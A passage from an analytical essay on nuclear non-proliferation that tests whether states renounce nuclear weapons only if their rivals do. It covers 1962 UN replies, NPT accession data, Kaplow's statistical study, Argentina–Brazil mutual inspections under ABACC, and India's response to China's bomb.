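Israel asked for binding mutual commitments between all the states concerned, with inspection "by each other". This is an unusually demanding form of the assurance premise, because rivals would inspect one another. Bulgaria, Albania and Romania favoured a nuclear-free zone in the Balkans.

Sweden offered to join a zone covering as much of northern and central Europe as possible, on the added condition that the nuclear powers agreed to stop testing. Sweden's neighbours had no part in meeting that condition, and a single nuclear power could block the whole scheme by refusing a test ban. The Swedes recognised this risk but on balance still wanted the condition. They also wanted the first agreement to last only about five years, with the right to end it at once if a war involving a nuclear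 power threatened. Sweden's representative repeated the demand for a test ban that October, according to the record of the United Nations' *First Committee, 1252nd Meeting* (1962).

A test ban would have committed any neighbour that signed it, as well as the great powers, to give up testing, which other countries can detect more easily than laboratory work. Sweden's condition therefore offered some reassurance about its neighbours, though Sweden defended it mainly as a fair contribution from the states that already had the bomb.

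Other governments wanted a promise from nearly everyone. Burma would commit only if all other countries without nuclear weapons gave the same undertaking. Nigeria wanted every independent country included and thought disarmament talks almost useless without the People's Republic of China, which was not then in the United Nations. Japan asked for simultaneous worldwide undertakings under international control, and for substantial progress towards banning both nuclear tests and the weapons themselves. New Zealand would have accepted either broad disarmament binding on all states or a binding promise by the nuclear powers not to use their weapons.

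The most common condition was general disarmament. About a dozen governments, most of them allies of the United States, would consider the question only as part of a programme that also covered conventional forces, or at least wanted it handled that way. They included Italy, Turkey, Luxembourg, Greece and the Philippines. Madagascar feared that anything less would leave non-nuclear countries defenceless against powerful imperialists "of one kind or another".

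Some states set no conditions. Cyprus agreed to an "unconditional undertaking", and Cambodia was "most desirous" of entering into one. Norway was ready to sign a treaty renouncing nuclear weapons of its own and thought special conditions unnecessary. India had no intention of making the bomb or accepting anyone else's, and was willing to commit to this in any general agreement or specific undertaking. Austria and Finland had already renounced nuclear weapons by treaty.

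These answers fit poorly with Sagan's corollary that non-nuclear states should hardly care what the nuclear powers do with their arsenals. Far more states asked for something from the nuclear powers than from their neighbors. Panama saw no reason to limit its sovereignty for the benefit of countries that had the bomb. Greece, a NATO member, had voted against the resolution because it thought nuclear weapons should not be the privilege of a few.

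### How far to believe the replies

The inquiry asked both whether countries would renounce their own nuclear weapons and whether they would refuse to host an ally's, and many governments answered the second question, which matters less here. A country could have no wish for its own bomb and still want American warheads on its territory. Edward Heath told the Commons that Britain had voted against the resolution because a ban on hosting contradicted NATO strategy (Hansard, 1961). The Netherlands wanted to stop the spread of national arsenals, but would discuss hosting only as part of general disarmament. Norway answered the two questions separately. It set no conditions on renouncing its own bomb, but would rule out hosting an ally's weapons only if this left the balance of power unchanged. If all the allies had separated the questions as clearly, many more might have made unconditional promises.

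The answers also split along Cold War lines. Soviet allies praised the Rapacki plan and blamed West Germany, while US allies wanted balanced disarmament under inspection. Poland had good reason to fear a German bomb in 1962, but it was also repeating Soviet policy.

Several of the countries whose answers would be most interesting are missing from the April collection. West Germany, the two Koreas and the People's Republic of China were not members of the United Nations. Egypt, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil were members, but the collection has no reply from any of them. Later that year Pakistan told the General Assembly of its "deep concern" about the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations record, but this does not show what it would have wanted in return for a promise.

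Australia's reply shows why counting stated conditions may miss a rival's influence. Australia asked for general disarmament with adequate controls, covering all militarily significant states, so it belongs with the governments that wanted a global agreement. But it explained its refusal by the rise in East Asia of "a military Power of great dimension and some ambition", which already had massive conventional forces and was seeking nuclear weapons. This power can only be China. Although Australia feared one country in particular, it asked for a global agreement because it doubted that any regional one could work in its part of the world.

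Public statements also committed governments to little. A government that wanted to keep its options open could demand general disarmament, knowing it was unlikely to happen. Israel wrote in favour of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons while it was building the reactor at Dimona, which outside analysts generally believe produced the plutonium for its bombs.

### What they did when there was a treaty to sign

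Most of these governments could later act on their answers by deciding whether to join the NPT. The table gives the year each became a party by ratifying or acceding, since signing alone does not make a state a party.

| Country | Condition in 1962 | Joined the NPT | State of the condition by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | promises from all independent countries, including China | 1968 | not met |
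| Poland | reciprocity, above all from West Germany | 1969 | not met; West Germany ratified in 1975 |
| Sweden | European zone and a test ban | 1970 | no zone; a 1963 ban still allowed underground tests |
| Australia | controlled general disarmament | 1973 | not met |
| Japan | progress on disarmament, global undertakings | 1976 | partly met |
| Burma | promises from all non-nuclear countries | 1992 | mostly met; India, Israel and Pakistan outside |
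| Chile | promises from all Latin American countries | 1995 | mostly met; Brazil and Cuba outside |
| Israel | mutual commitments and mutual inspection | never | not met |
| India | none | never | none to meet |

Most of the governments that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty early did so without getting what they had asked for. India had attached no conditions to its promise of restraint in 1962, but the promise evidently depended on something, because India stayed out of the treaty. China's 1964 nuclear test could explain the change, and so could the discrimination that India complained of.

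Poland is the strongest counterexample to a literal reading of "if, and only if". When Poland ratified the treaty, West Germany, the rival it had named, had not signed and would not ratify for almost six years. In the argument's defence, West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, so Poland already had some reassurance. Poland also had a nuclear-armed protector that wanted the treaty and could insist that Poland join.

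Chile's actions matched its stated position most closely. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, allowed a country to ratify without being bound until all the others had ratified. Chile ratified it in 1974 but waited to be bound until Argentina ratified in January 1994. It joined the NPT in May 1995, three months after Argentina.

The NPT did not let a state make its membership conditional on a rival's. It came into force once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any forty other states had ratified, whether or not a particular state's rival was among them. A government that wanted to join only if its rival did had to arrange this itself, usually by delaying. Egypt signed in 1968 but put off ratification while Israel stayed out. It ratified in 1981, although Israel still had not joined. Pakistan has said repeatedly that it would sign if India did,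 an offer that requires little of Pakistan as long as India refuses.

In September 1990, South Africa offered to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty if the other states of southern Africa made an equal commitment. Zambia and Tanzania joined in May 1991, and South Africa followed in July. South Africa's government had already decided to scrap its bombs, and none of those neighbours could have built one, so the condition did not determine whether South Africa kept its weapons, even though the sequence fits conditional restraint. The condition affected when South Africa signed and perhaps made a retreat look like part of a deal.

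Elsewhere, rivals joined the NPT many years apart. Iraq joined in 1969 and Iran in 1970, but Saudi Arabia waited until 1988. South Korea joined in 1975, ten years before North Korea. These gaps do not refute the neighbour argument, because the argument is about weapons programmes, and a country can go without one before it signs the treaty. For the same reason, rivals joining together does not prove much. By Kaplow's count, 51 countries joined in the 1990s, when the end of the Cold War had changed the calculations of nearly all of them at once.

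### Do violations breed violations?

Researchers can at least use statistics to study how states behave. Kaplow asks whether NPT members are more likely to seek the bomb when the treaty's record is getting worse. They should be if each complies only while it expects others to.

His data cover NPT members from 1968 to 2010, excluding the five nuclear-weapon states. Each observation is one country in one year. The outcome is whether the country had a nuclear weapons programme that year, and the main explanatory variable is the change in the number of violators over the previous three years. He counts any member with a weapons programme as a violator, regardless of what the IAEA had found.

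Kaplow uses a logit model, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each variable. In his simplest version, one more violator in the three-year trend roughly doubles the odds that a given member has a programme (coefficient 0.697, standard error 0.144, 5,662 observations). Allowing for sampling error, the odds rise by a factor of between about 1.5 and 2.7. The result hardly changes when he adds the strength of inspections, national wealth, nuclear assistance, recent wars, alliances and the behaviour of rivals.

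This is weaker evidence for the assurance premise than it would be if the trend measured only what other countries were doing. Kaplow counts all violators and mentions no exclusion for the country whose behaviour he is predicting, so a country's own programme adds one to the trend in the same years in which the model is used to explain that programme.

An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a treaty has 100 members for 30 years, and no member reacts to what any other does. Only one ever seeks the bomb, in years 11 to 13.

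| Three-year trend | Years | Observations | Observations with a programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 11–13 | 300 | 3 |
| 0 | 1–10 and 17–30 | 2,400 | 0 |
| −1 | 14–16 | 300 | 0 |

Every programme falls in a period when violations are rising, so the trend seems to predict cheating perfectly. But each country's trend includes its own programme. The apparent effect disappears when that programme is left out, because the cheating country's trend is then zero throughout, while the other 99 countries see violations rise and start no programmes.

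The example shows that a positive coefficient could appear even if no government ever responded to another. It does not show that Kaplow's whole result is an artefact, because real programmes usually last longer than three years, which weakens the effect, and in some years several countries started or stopped programmes. He reports similar results when he looks only at the start of programmes, or measures the trend over one year or five, but a country's own decision could enter all of these measures too. A better test would count only other countries' violations from earlier years.

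The data also contain less information than 5,662 observations normally would, because the trend is the same for every member in a given year and so has only 43 values. Kaplow's standard errors account for the similarity in a country's behaviour from one year to the next, but not for events that affect all members in the same year, such as an oil crisis or the collapse of the Soviet Union. The true uncertainty is probably larger than he reports.

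Some of the estimates are also suspiciously large. The trend ranges from −3 to +4 over the period, and doubling the odds at each of those seven steps multiplies them by about 130. Only nine countries had a weapons programme while they were NPT members, so a few decisions in the 1970s and 1990s strongly influence the estimates.

### Better inspections and a more believable record

Kaplow has a second test that bears on the assurance premise. A record without violations, like a single clean report, should be more reassuring when inspection is strong. He therefore lets the effect of the trend vary with the share of members that have full safeguards agreements, not counting those with a small quantities protocol.

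In this version, one more violator changes the log-odds by −0.978 + 6.217*s*, where *s* is the share of members with full safeguards. The effect is zero when *s* is about 16 per cent. When *s* is 30 per cent, the effect is 0.89, which multiplies the odds by 2.4. Kaplow finds no significant effect when inspection is weak, but a potentially large one once at least a quarter of members accept it.

This is what one would expect if governments learned from the treaty's record and knew when to trust it. He also finds fewer programmes when more members accept full inspections, and more when a higher share have the small quantities protocol. But these findings rely on the same trend, which may be contaminated in the same way. The shares also change slowly, so it is hard to separate the effect of better inspection from that of everything else that changed between 1970 and 2010.

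Even if the findings are right, they would support a worldwide kind of assurance, in which governments watch the treaty as a whole, rather than Sagan's kind, in which they watch their neighbours. Kaplow allows that a government may care more about some countries' compliance than others', but his trend gives a programme in Libya the same weight for South Korea as one in North Korea.

### What happens when the violator is a rival

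Kaplow tests the reaction premise separately, with a variable for whether a country has a rival that is seeking nuclear weapons or already has them. The coefficient is positive in all three versions that include it, but never statistically significant. In the first, it is 1.240 (standard error 0.879).

The estimate is that a nuclear rival makes the odds of a programme about three and a half times as high, but the margin of error runs from a reduction of more than a third to a nearly twentyfold increase. The data are too limited to establish whether the reaction premise is true, so the result does not show that rivals are irrelevant.

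Kaplow studies only treaty members, which avoids treating outsiders as if they had broken a promise but also leaves out some of the most relevant countries. India, Pakistan and Israel never appear, and South Africa, Argentina and Brazil are missing until the 1990s. If a government that fears its rival's programme stays out of the treaty so that it can respond, a study of members will miss its response. This probably makes the measured effect of rivals too small.

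Other studies include countries outside the treaty. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way's *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004) found that states in lasting rivalries and military disputes were more likely to seek the bomb, and that states with a great-power ally were less likely to. This supports the general view that fear drives proliferation, but it is only indirect evidence for the reaction premise, because a country can fear the tanks of a rival that has no nuclear programme, as South Africa did.

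Philipp Bleek found that reactive proliferation, meaning a state's pursuit of nuclear weapons in response to a rival's, is less common than the usual warnings of a domino effect imply. Nicholas Miller's *Nuclear Dominoes* (2014) offers a reason. He argues that several governments did begin to move towards the bomb after China's 1964 test, but that the United States, fearing a chain reaction, worked harder to stop them and so helped to prevent one.

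If Miller is right, the reaction premise is truer than it appears from the statistics, because great powers intervened to suppress reactions where they were most likely. This would fit the account of the treaty as a superpower cartel better than the idea that neighbours reassured each other. Any test of the premise would also have to include the American record.

### Who signs in the first place

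Members of the treaty have had far fewer weapons programmes than non-members. This difference does not by itself show that the treaty restrains anyone, because the countries that join most readily are those that never wanted a bomb and would have done without one anyway.

In their 1962 replies, before there was a treaty, some states already tied their restraint to the threats they faced. The Congo was ready to renounce nuclear weapons unconditionally because, it said, it was not threatened with a direct nuclear attack. Australia, which did feel threatened, refused.

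Suppose there are 100 countries. Eighty would never build a bomb, and 70 of these join the treaty. The other 20 are tempted, and half of them join. Four in ten of the tempted countries start a programme whether or not they have joined, so the treaty has no effect. Yet 4 of the 80 members (5 per cent) have a programme, compared with 4 of the 20 outsiders (20 per cent), so membership seems to cut the risk by three-quarters. The difference disappears only if a researcher compares the tempted countries with each other, and researchers cannot see which countries were tempted.

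The bias may sometimes instead make the treaty look less effective than it is, because some members are more dangerous than the average non-member. A government that plans to cheat can join to get civil nuclear help, and others join only because a great power has forced them to.

Alliances raise a similar difficulty. In Kaplow's results, members with a nuclear-armed ally had 10 to 16 times the odds of a weapons programme that other members had, depending on the version of the analysis. Singh and Way found the opposite, and security guarantees are meant to discourage such programmes. American protection is unlikely to have made South Korea want a bomb. A country in danger is more likely both to seek an ally and to consider a bomb, so the two tend to occur together.

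In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that countries in the NPT were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation worldwide. This is roughly what one would expect if most of the states that joined were already willing to forgo nuclear weapons. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for each state's inclination to join, and still found that ratifying the NPT was associated with a lower likelihood of seeking the bomb.

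Their evidence that the treaty restrains some of its members is better, though it depends on how well anyone can estimate a government's inclinations from outside. It does not show how the restraint works. A treaty could hold a government back by reassuring it about its neighbours, as the assurance premise requires, but also by exposing it to sanctions, strengthening officials at home who oppose a bomb, or making nuclear technology harder to buy. All of these would lower the number of programmes among members, so comparing members with outsiders cannot show which of them caused the restraint.

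The reaction premise is also hard to test by counting cases of reactive proliferation. If the threat of a matching bomb works, as in the repeated game, few governments will build first, so such cases will be rare. The evidence would count against the neighbour argument only if states whose rivals built the bomb usually chose not to follow, even when they had the means and no protector to rely on.

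## How Argentina and Brazil gave up their programmes together

The history of two rivals can show whether one government's restraint led to the other's, which statistics on dozens of countries cannot. In the 1970s, Argentina and Brazil were both military dictatorships learning to make bomb material in plants that no foreign inspector visited. By the mid-1990s, each was letting the other's inspectors into all its nuclear plants. This case seems to fit the neighbour argument better than any other, except that neither country had yet joined the NPT when it opened its plants to the other.

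### The two programmes

Argentina's programme was initially ahead of Brazil's. Its first power reactor, Atucha I, began operating in 1974 and ran on natural uranium, so the country did not have to buy enriched fuel abroad. In 1978 Argentina began building a plant at Ezeiza to separate plutonium and, in secret, another at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia to enrich uranium.

Brazil first tried to buy nuclear technology. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply up to eight reactors and enrichment and reprocessing plants, all under inspection. A few years later the armed forces started their own projects. Estado de Minas' *Por que o Brasil não possui armas nucleares* (2026) describes a "parallel programme" in which parts of the navy, army and air force tried to master enrichment and studied nuclear explosives. In the Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazonian state of Pará, engineers dug a shaft deep enough for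 an underground nuclear test.

Neither country built a bomb, and probably neither government ever decided to. According to Estado de Minas, Brazilian officers argued that the country needed every technological option because of regional rivalries and distrust of the great powers. Both countries also claimed the right to "peaceful nuclear explosions" for work such as digging canals. The same devices could destroy a city, and India had also called its 1974 test peaceful.

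The order of events fits the premise that each country was reacting to the other, but their programmes may have been parallel responses to Washington. Brazil made its German deal in 1975, Argentina began its two plants in 1978, and the Brazilian armed forces were working on their own programme by about 1979. In 1978 the United States also passed a law restricting nuclear exports to countries that refused full inspection. Argentina and Brazil both refused it, so each had a reason to make its own fuel whatever the other did.

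### Presidents visit each other's plants

The most serious quarrel between the two governments in the 1970s was over the Itaipu dam, which Brazil and Paraguay were building on the Paraná river, upstream of Argentina. Argentina feared for its own dams and ports. The three countries settled the dispute in October 1979. In May 1980 Brazil's president, João Figueiredo, went to Buenos Aires and signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation with Jorge Videla, the head of the Argentine junta. The agreement covered research and trade but not inspections.

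In November 1983 Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium. Its outgoing military government told Brazil's president, João Figueiredo, before it told the public. Raúl Alfonsín, an elected civilian, became Argentina's president that December. In 1985 José Sarney became Brazil's first civilian president in 21 years. The two presidents met that November at Foz do Iguaçu, on the border, and set up a joint working group on nuclear policy. Alfonsín wanted mutual inspections, but Brazil was not ready for them.

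The two presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants. In July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. That September, Sarney told Alfonsín that Brazil had also enriched uranium, before the public announcement. Alfonsín toured the Brazilian navy's enrichment plant at Aramar in April 1988, and Sarney visited Argentina's plant at Ezeiza that November.

An invitation to tour a rival's plant is reassuring only if a government with something to hide is less likely to issue one, because a president on a guided tour will not find a hidden bomb programme. Suppose Brazil thought there was a 60 per cent chance that Argentina was restrained, and that half of restrained governments, but only a tenth of those building a bomb, would open such a plant to a rival. Of 100 governments like Argentina's, 30 of the 60 restrained ones and 4 of the 40 building a bomb would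 send an invitation. Receiving one would therefore raise Brazil's confidence that Argentina was restrained to 88 per cent (30 out of 34), slightly more than a clean report from the better inspectors did in the earlier example.

Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, who succeeded Alfonsín and Sarney, went much further. In September 1990 Collor threw lime into the Cachimbo shaft in front of cameras, and he told the United Nations that Brazil rejected nuclear tests even for peaceful purposes. On 28 November he and Menem announced a common nuclear policy at Foz do Iguaçu. They promised a joint system to account for nuclear material, an agreement with the IAEA, and steps to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco into force in their countries.

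Argentina and Brazil signed a bilateral agreement on 18 July 1991. It banned peaceful nuclear explosions along with bombs, because nobody could tell the two kinds of device apart. It also set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Under the agreement, each country's promise depended on the other's compliance, since either could suspend or end the agreement if the other seriously breached it. In December 1991 the two countries and ABACC signed a four-party agreement with the IAEA, which took effect in March 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in February 1995 and Brazil in September 1998.

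Both countries kept their ability to enrich uranium but gave up secrecy and their claim to a right to nuclear explosives. Either could still start a bomb programme, though the other would probably find out.

### How the rivals inspect each other

ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the inspectors are employees of the two countries' nuclear industries whom ABACC calls up for particular missions. In 2024 it had 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines to choose from and used 55 of them. A permanent secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians runs the system with eleven administrative staff. The top two posts alternate between the countries every year. A commission of four, two from each country, sits above the secretariat.

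ABACC and the IAEA coordinate their visits and share some equipment, but each reaches its own conclusions.

| ABACC's work in 2024 | In Argentina | In Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities, including some under construction | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Enrichment facilities among them | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 | 112 |
| Unannounced inspections among them | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Checks of plant designs | 39 | 22 | 61 |
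| Days of inspection work | 156 | 387 | 543 |

The Brazilian total was unusually high because the Angra 2 power station was moving spent fuel into dry storage, which required inspectors on site almost continuously from April to September. Even so, 543 days is about what two or three full-time employees work in a year. Inspectors also placed 1,265 seals, and ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. In 2025 ABACC carried out 119 inspections at 75 facilities.

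An Argentine engineer has a stronger reason than most IAEA inspectors to look hard for a Brazilian bomb, because Argentina would be in more danger from one. Argentina is therefore more likely to trust the engineer's report if it finds nothing. In its 1962 reply to the UN inquiry, Israel had asked for rivals to inspect each other, and Argentina and Brazil later did so.

Chile had less reason to be reassured by Argentina and Brazil's inspections of each other. If the two became close enough friends, each might overlook the other's violations, and Chile would have no inspectors of its own to catch them. The IAEA's part in the system matters most to outside countries like Chile. It also protects each rival from false accusations by the other, because a second set of inspectors can check the evidence.

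### "If, and only if" as a treaty clause

Latin America had a treaty against nuclear weapons before the NPT existed. TRANSCEND's *Treaty of Tlatelolco* traces it to a Brazilian proposal at the United Nations in 1962, shortly before the Cuban missile crisis won the idea wide support. The negotiations ended in Mexico City in 1967. By then the armed forces had seized power in Brazil, and it was among the countries that wanted to delay being bound by the treaty.

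The compromise was an unusual rule on entry into force. The treaty would bind a state only when four conditions were met:

- Every state in the region had ratified.
- Outside countries with territories in the zone, such as France and the Netherlands, had agreed to keep those territories free of nuclear weapons.
- All the nuclear powers had promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the members.
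- The members had concluded safeguards agreements with the IAEA.

But any state could waive these conditions and be bound at once. The treaty's duties apply only to "Contracting Parties", which Article 2 of the IAEA's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* defines as states for which the treaty is in force. A state could therefore ratify without a waiver and still have no duties under the treaty.

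A state that ratifies conditionally is not bound until the others join, so it runs no legal risk of being the only one to show restraint and does not need to trust them. But the others learn almost nothing from its ratification, because a government that wants a bomb can ratify on the same terms. Brazil ratified conditionally in 1968, and its armed forces began their secret nuclear projects about ten years later.

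The clause also gave every state a veto. Argentina signed but did not ratify, and Cuba did not sign, so the conditions remained unmet for decades. Most Latin American governments waived them. Bolivia, which borders Argentina, Brazil and Chile, was bound in February 1969, 25 years before any of the three. That counts against a literal "if, and only if", but not strongly, because Bolivia had no prospect of building a bomb.

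These are the dates for the three countries that held back, mostly from an encyclopedia article, *Treaty of Tlatelolco*:

| | Argentina | Brazil | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Tlatelolco | September 1967 | May 1967 | February 1967 |
| Ratified it | January 1994 | January 1968 | October 1974 |
| Bound by it | 18 January 1994 | 30 May 1994 | 18 January 1994 |
| Joined the NPT | February 1995 | September 1998 | May 1995 |

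The *Declaration By the Governments of Argentina, Brazil and Chile*, made on 26 August 1992 and circulated by the IAEA, concerned bringing the treaty into force for the three countries. That month the treaty's members amended it to make the IAEA solely responsible for special inspections. Argentina and Brazil preferred this to inspections by the treaty's own organisation.

Argentina, Brazil and Chile agreed to be bound by the Treaty of Tlatelolco before Cuba joined, waiving the condition that every state in the region join first. Cuba did not ratify until 2002. Chile had waited only for Argentina, with which it had nearly gone to war in 1978, and Brazil followed four months later. Their lawyers had insisted on a condition covering the whole region, but in practice one or two neighbours were enough. This is some of the best evidence that a state's nuclear restraint depends on its neighbours,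 because the three governments could have kept waiting for Cuba and chose not to.

The timing of the waivers has other possible explanations. By 1994 all three countries had elected governments that wanted better relations with the rest of the world, and a joint ceremony was good publicity. The Argentine and Brazilian plants were also already under ABACC inspection, so the waivers required little more of either country.

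### What Argentina and Brazil had to fear

Brazilian troops last fought an Argentine government in 1852, when they helped rebel provinces overthrow Juan Manuel de Rosas. In Correio Braziliense's *Por que o Brasil não tem bomba atômica, como propõe Renan Santos?* (2026), Carlo Patti, a historian of Brazil's nuclear programme, says that Brazil has no bomb because it does not need one and that Argentina was never a real threat. If Patti is right, Brazil could have done without nuclear weapons even knowing less about Argentina's nuclear plants, so the case is little help in judging how inspection might restrain rivals such as India and Pakistan.

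A defender of the neighbour argument can reply that governments may fear an arms race without expecting an invasion. An Argentine nuclear test would have put any Brazilian government under pressure to respond. Both countries could enrich uranium by the late 1980s, so neither could count on a long monopoly. Repeated-game theory predicts that each country does better by showing restraint under these conditions. But neither government had to respond to a nuclear test by the other, so we don't know what either would have done.

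Domestic politics explains some of what the security argument leaves out. Civilian presidents in both countries wanted control over programmes that the military had started, and an agreement with a foreign government gave them a reason to demand full accounts from their officers. Menem and Collor were also opening their economies and needed foreign credit and technology. But two military presidents signed the first nuclear accord, and the Brazilian armed forces kept their projects going for five years under Sarney, a civilian. Civilian rule therefore cannot explain why the rivals started talking, though it may well explain why they eventually agreed to inspections.

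Norms also had some influence. Brazil's 1988 constitution restricts nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, and by 1990 nearly every other country in Latin America had accepted the regional ban on nuclear weapons. But both governments had long rejected the NPT as unequal, so they can hardly have been following that treaty's norm. Their shared resentment of it may even have helped. The bilateral agreement gives both members the same status, so each could accept the other's inspectors without admitting that five distant powers deserved special rights.

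Foreign suppliers are another possible cause. In August 1990 West Germany, which had sold nuclear technology to both countries, announced that new customers would have to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The Foz do Iguaçu declaration followed three months later. If Argentina and Brazil wanted nuclear trade, they had to satisfy the IAEA as well as each other, which may be why they signed the four-party agreement. The German announcement cannot explain the earlier presidential visits of 1987 and 1988. Those visits are also hard to explain on Verdier's account, in which great powers pay or pressure rivals into restraint, because each president was reassuring his neighbour and had no obvious payment to expect from anyone else.

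### Whether inspections created the trust

ABACC began inspections in 1992. By then the two countries had settled the dam dispute, their presidents had toured each other's most sensitive plants, and Collor had closed the test shaft. The inspectors mostly confirmed trust that already existed. If the two governments had been as suspicious of each other in 1987 as those of India and Pakistan were, Alfonsín would probably not have shown Sarney around Pilcaniyeu, and no inspectorate would have followed.

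The assurance premise needs a different order of events, in which inspections come before confidence. It also credits the NPT with providing the inspections, but Argentina and Brazil reached their arrangement without the treaty. Neither country appeared to worry during the more than three years when Argentina was a member and Brazil was not. By the time Brazil joined, ABACC and the IAEA had been inspecting its plants for years.

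Each step towards ABACC gave both sides a little information at low risk. The 1980 accord required only cooperation, Argentina gave up almost nothing by giving advance notice in 1983, and the presidential visits revealed plants whose existence was already public. Each government could see how its rival had behaved before offering more, which is how Jervis thought suspicious states should proceed. Inspection was the last step and the only permanent one.

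ABACC's main contribution may be that its inspections continue after friendly presidents leave office. In 2024 it completed its full plan of inspections even though Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had called his Brazilian counterpart, Lula da Silva, a corrupt communist. This was not a severe test, because neither president seems to have suspected the other of building a bomb.

A harder case would be a Brazilian government that openly wanted nuclear weapons. Correio Braziliense reports that Renan Santos, a candidate in the 2026 presidential election, said in August that Brazil would have to discuss having them if it wanted to be among the world's five greatest nations. He did not think the country could have them within ten years. Argentina would have a good chance of seeing such a government's preparations if the inspectors stayed, and could treat their expulsion as a warning.

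### The dispute over submarine fuel

Brazil has wanted a nuclear-powered submarine since the late 1970s. The boat would carry conventional torpedoes, and the NPT allows a non-nuclear-weapon state to use a reactor for military propulsion. But a submarine can stay at sea for months with its uranium out of the inspectors' reach. In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025), Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, describes a "safeguards gap" in which inspectors could lose track of material that a state might divert to a weapon.

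Under Article 13 of the four-party agreement, Brazil must agree special procedures with the IAEA before it uses nuclear material for naval propulsion. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), Brazil announced in December 2021 that it wanted to begin talks and submitted a proposal in May 2022, and the IAEA replied that November with its own ideas for checking the fuel while protecting military secrets. Inspectors from the IAEA and ABACC have also examined the land-based prototype reactor during construction. In November 2026, Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* noted that Brazil was still negotiating and that no country had yet concluded such an arrangement. Australia and South Korea are also seeking arrangements for their submarines.

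The disagreement is partly about the Additional Protocol, which Brazil has still not accepted. In *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão*, a March 2026 interview in Correio Braziliense, Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who runs the navy's nuclear programme, opposed signing it to end the impasse. He said Brazil could not make concessions that compromised its defence. At the 2026 NPT Review Conference, Brazil called such protocols "voluntary, sovereign instruments" and rejected a "one-size-fits-all approach" to naval reactors.

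Other governments have been polite about the project but want firm guarantees. When the IAEA Board discussed it in November 2025, Japan's Shimizu (2025), in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, welcomed faster technical talks, described full safeguards together with the Additional Protocol as the current standard for verification, and urged every state to accept both. In *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna wanted the IAEA's technical staff to work out any arrangement without political interference. Australia has an interest in this because it might be the next country to need such an arrangement.

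Argentina is better placed than either of them, because ABACC takes part in the talks and Argentine inspectors can visit the Brazilian plants that will make the fuel. It also has little basis for complaining about the protocol, since the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor lists none in force for Argentina. The negotiators have plenty of time to reach an agreement. Rabello expects the navy to launch the submarine in 2037, thirteen years later than it first planned, and said a shortage of money could delay it further.

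In explaining why he wanted the submarine, Rabello said that every threat to Brazil had come from the sea. He was uneasy about the United States, which he still called a partner, but did not give Argentina as a reason. In January 2026 American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. By August the Brazilian government feared American military intervention in Brazil itself, according to RTP's *Lula da Silva defende enriquecimento de urânio no Brasil para fins pacíficos*, and Argentine inspectors cannot relieve that fear.

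## How states reacted when a rival got the bomb

Neither Argentina nor Brazil built a bomb, so their history tests only half of Sagan's claim. The other half is that a state abstains only if its neighbours do, which implies that it should stop abstaining once a neighbour gets the bomb. Several states have been in this position, and some built their own bombs, often slowly, while others never did.

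### India after the Chinese test

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, two years after fighting a border war with India. According to the security model, India had to follow, but it did not explode a nuclear device until May 1974. Sagan thinks the model cannot explain this delay. American intelligence agencies had estimated in 1963 that India could test within four or five years. A badly frightened government would have started a crash programme or looked hard for a nuclear protector, and India did neither. Its officials rejected bilateral guarantees as incompatible with non-alignment, refused to consider foreign bases, and publicly doubted that any guarantee was credible.

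Indian officials argued for years over whether to build a bomb. The prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed it, partly because of estimates that it would cost $42–84 million. Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that India could have one bomb in 18 months, and fifty for less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors and the plants for separating plutonium. Shastri compromised by allowing secret work that would let India set off a "peaceful" explosion within six months of a decision. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed even this work and stopped it. After Sarabhai died in 1971, scientists who wanted a test lobbied Indira Gandhi, by then prime minister, and she approved one.

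Sagan points to how few people Indira Gandhi consulted before India's 1974 test. The defence minister learned of the final decision ten days before the test and the foreign minister 48 hours before. Nobody asked the armed forces how nuclear weapons would affect their war plans. The test also came at a convenient time for Gandhi, since a recession and riots had reduced her popularity to a record low and she was trying to break a railway strike. In a poll that June, 91 per cent of literate adults knew about the test, and 90 per cent of those were proud of it. Support for Gandhi rose by a third within a month.

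This is good evidence that the test helped her, but weaker evidence that she ordered it for that reason. Sagan acknowledges that nobody knows why she agreed. Prime Minister Shastri did not want a bomb, yet he took the first step towards a test, a secret project, soon after the Chinese explosion. China's test probably pushed India's programme forward without determining whether or when India would conduct a test.

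When India tested again in May 1998, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton about the nuclear-armed state on India's border, meaning China, though Sagan distrusts such statements. By then China had had the bomb for 34 years. The prospect of a response that slow would not deter a rival from building the bomb if it cared only about the next few years. It was never likely to deter China, whose programme was aimed at the United States and later the Soviet Union.

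### Pakistan after the Indian test

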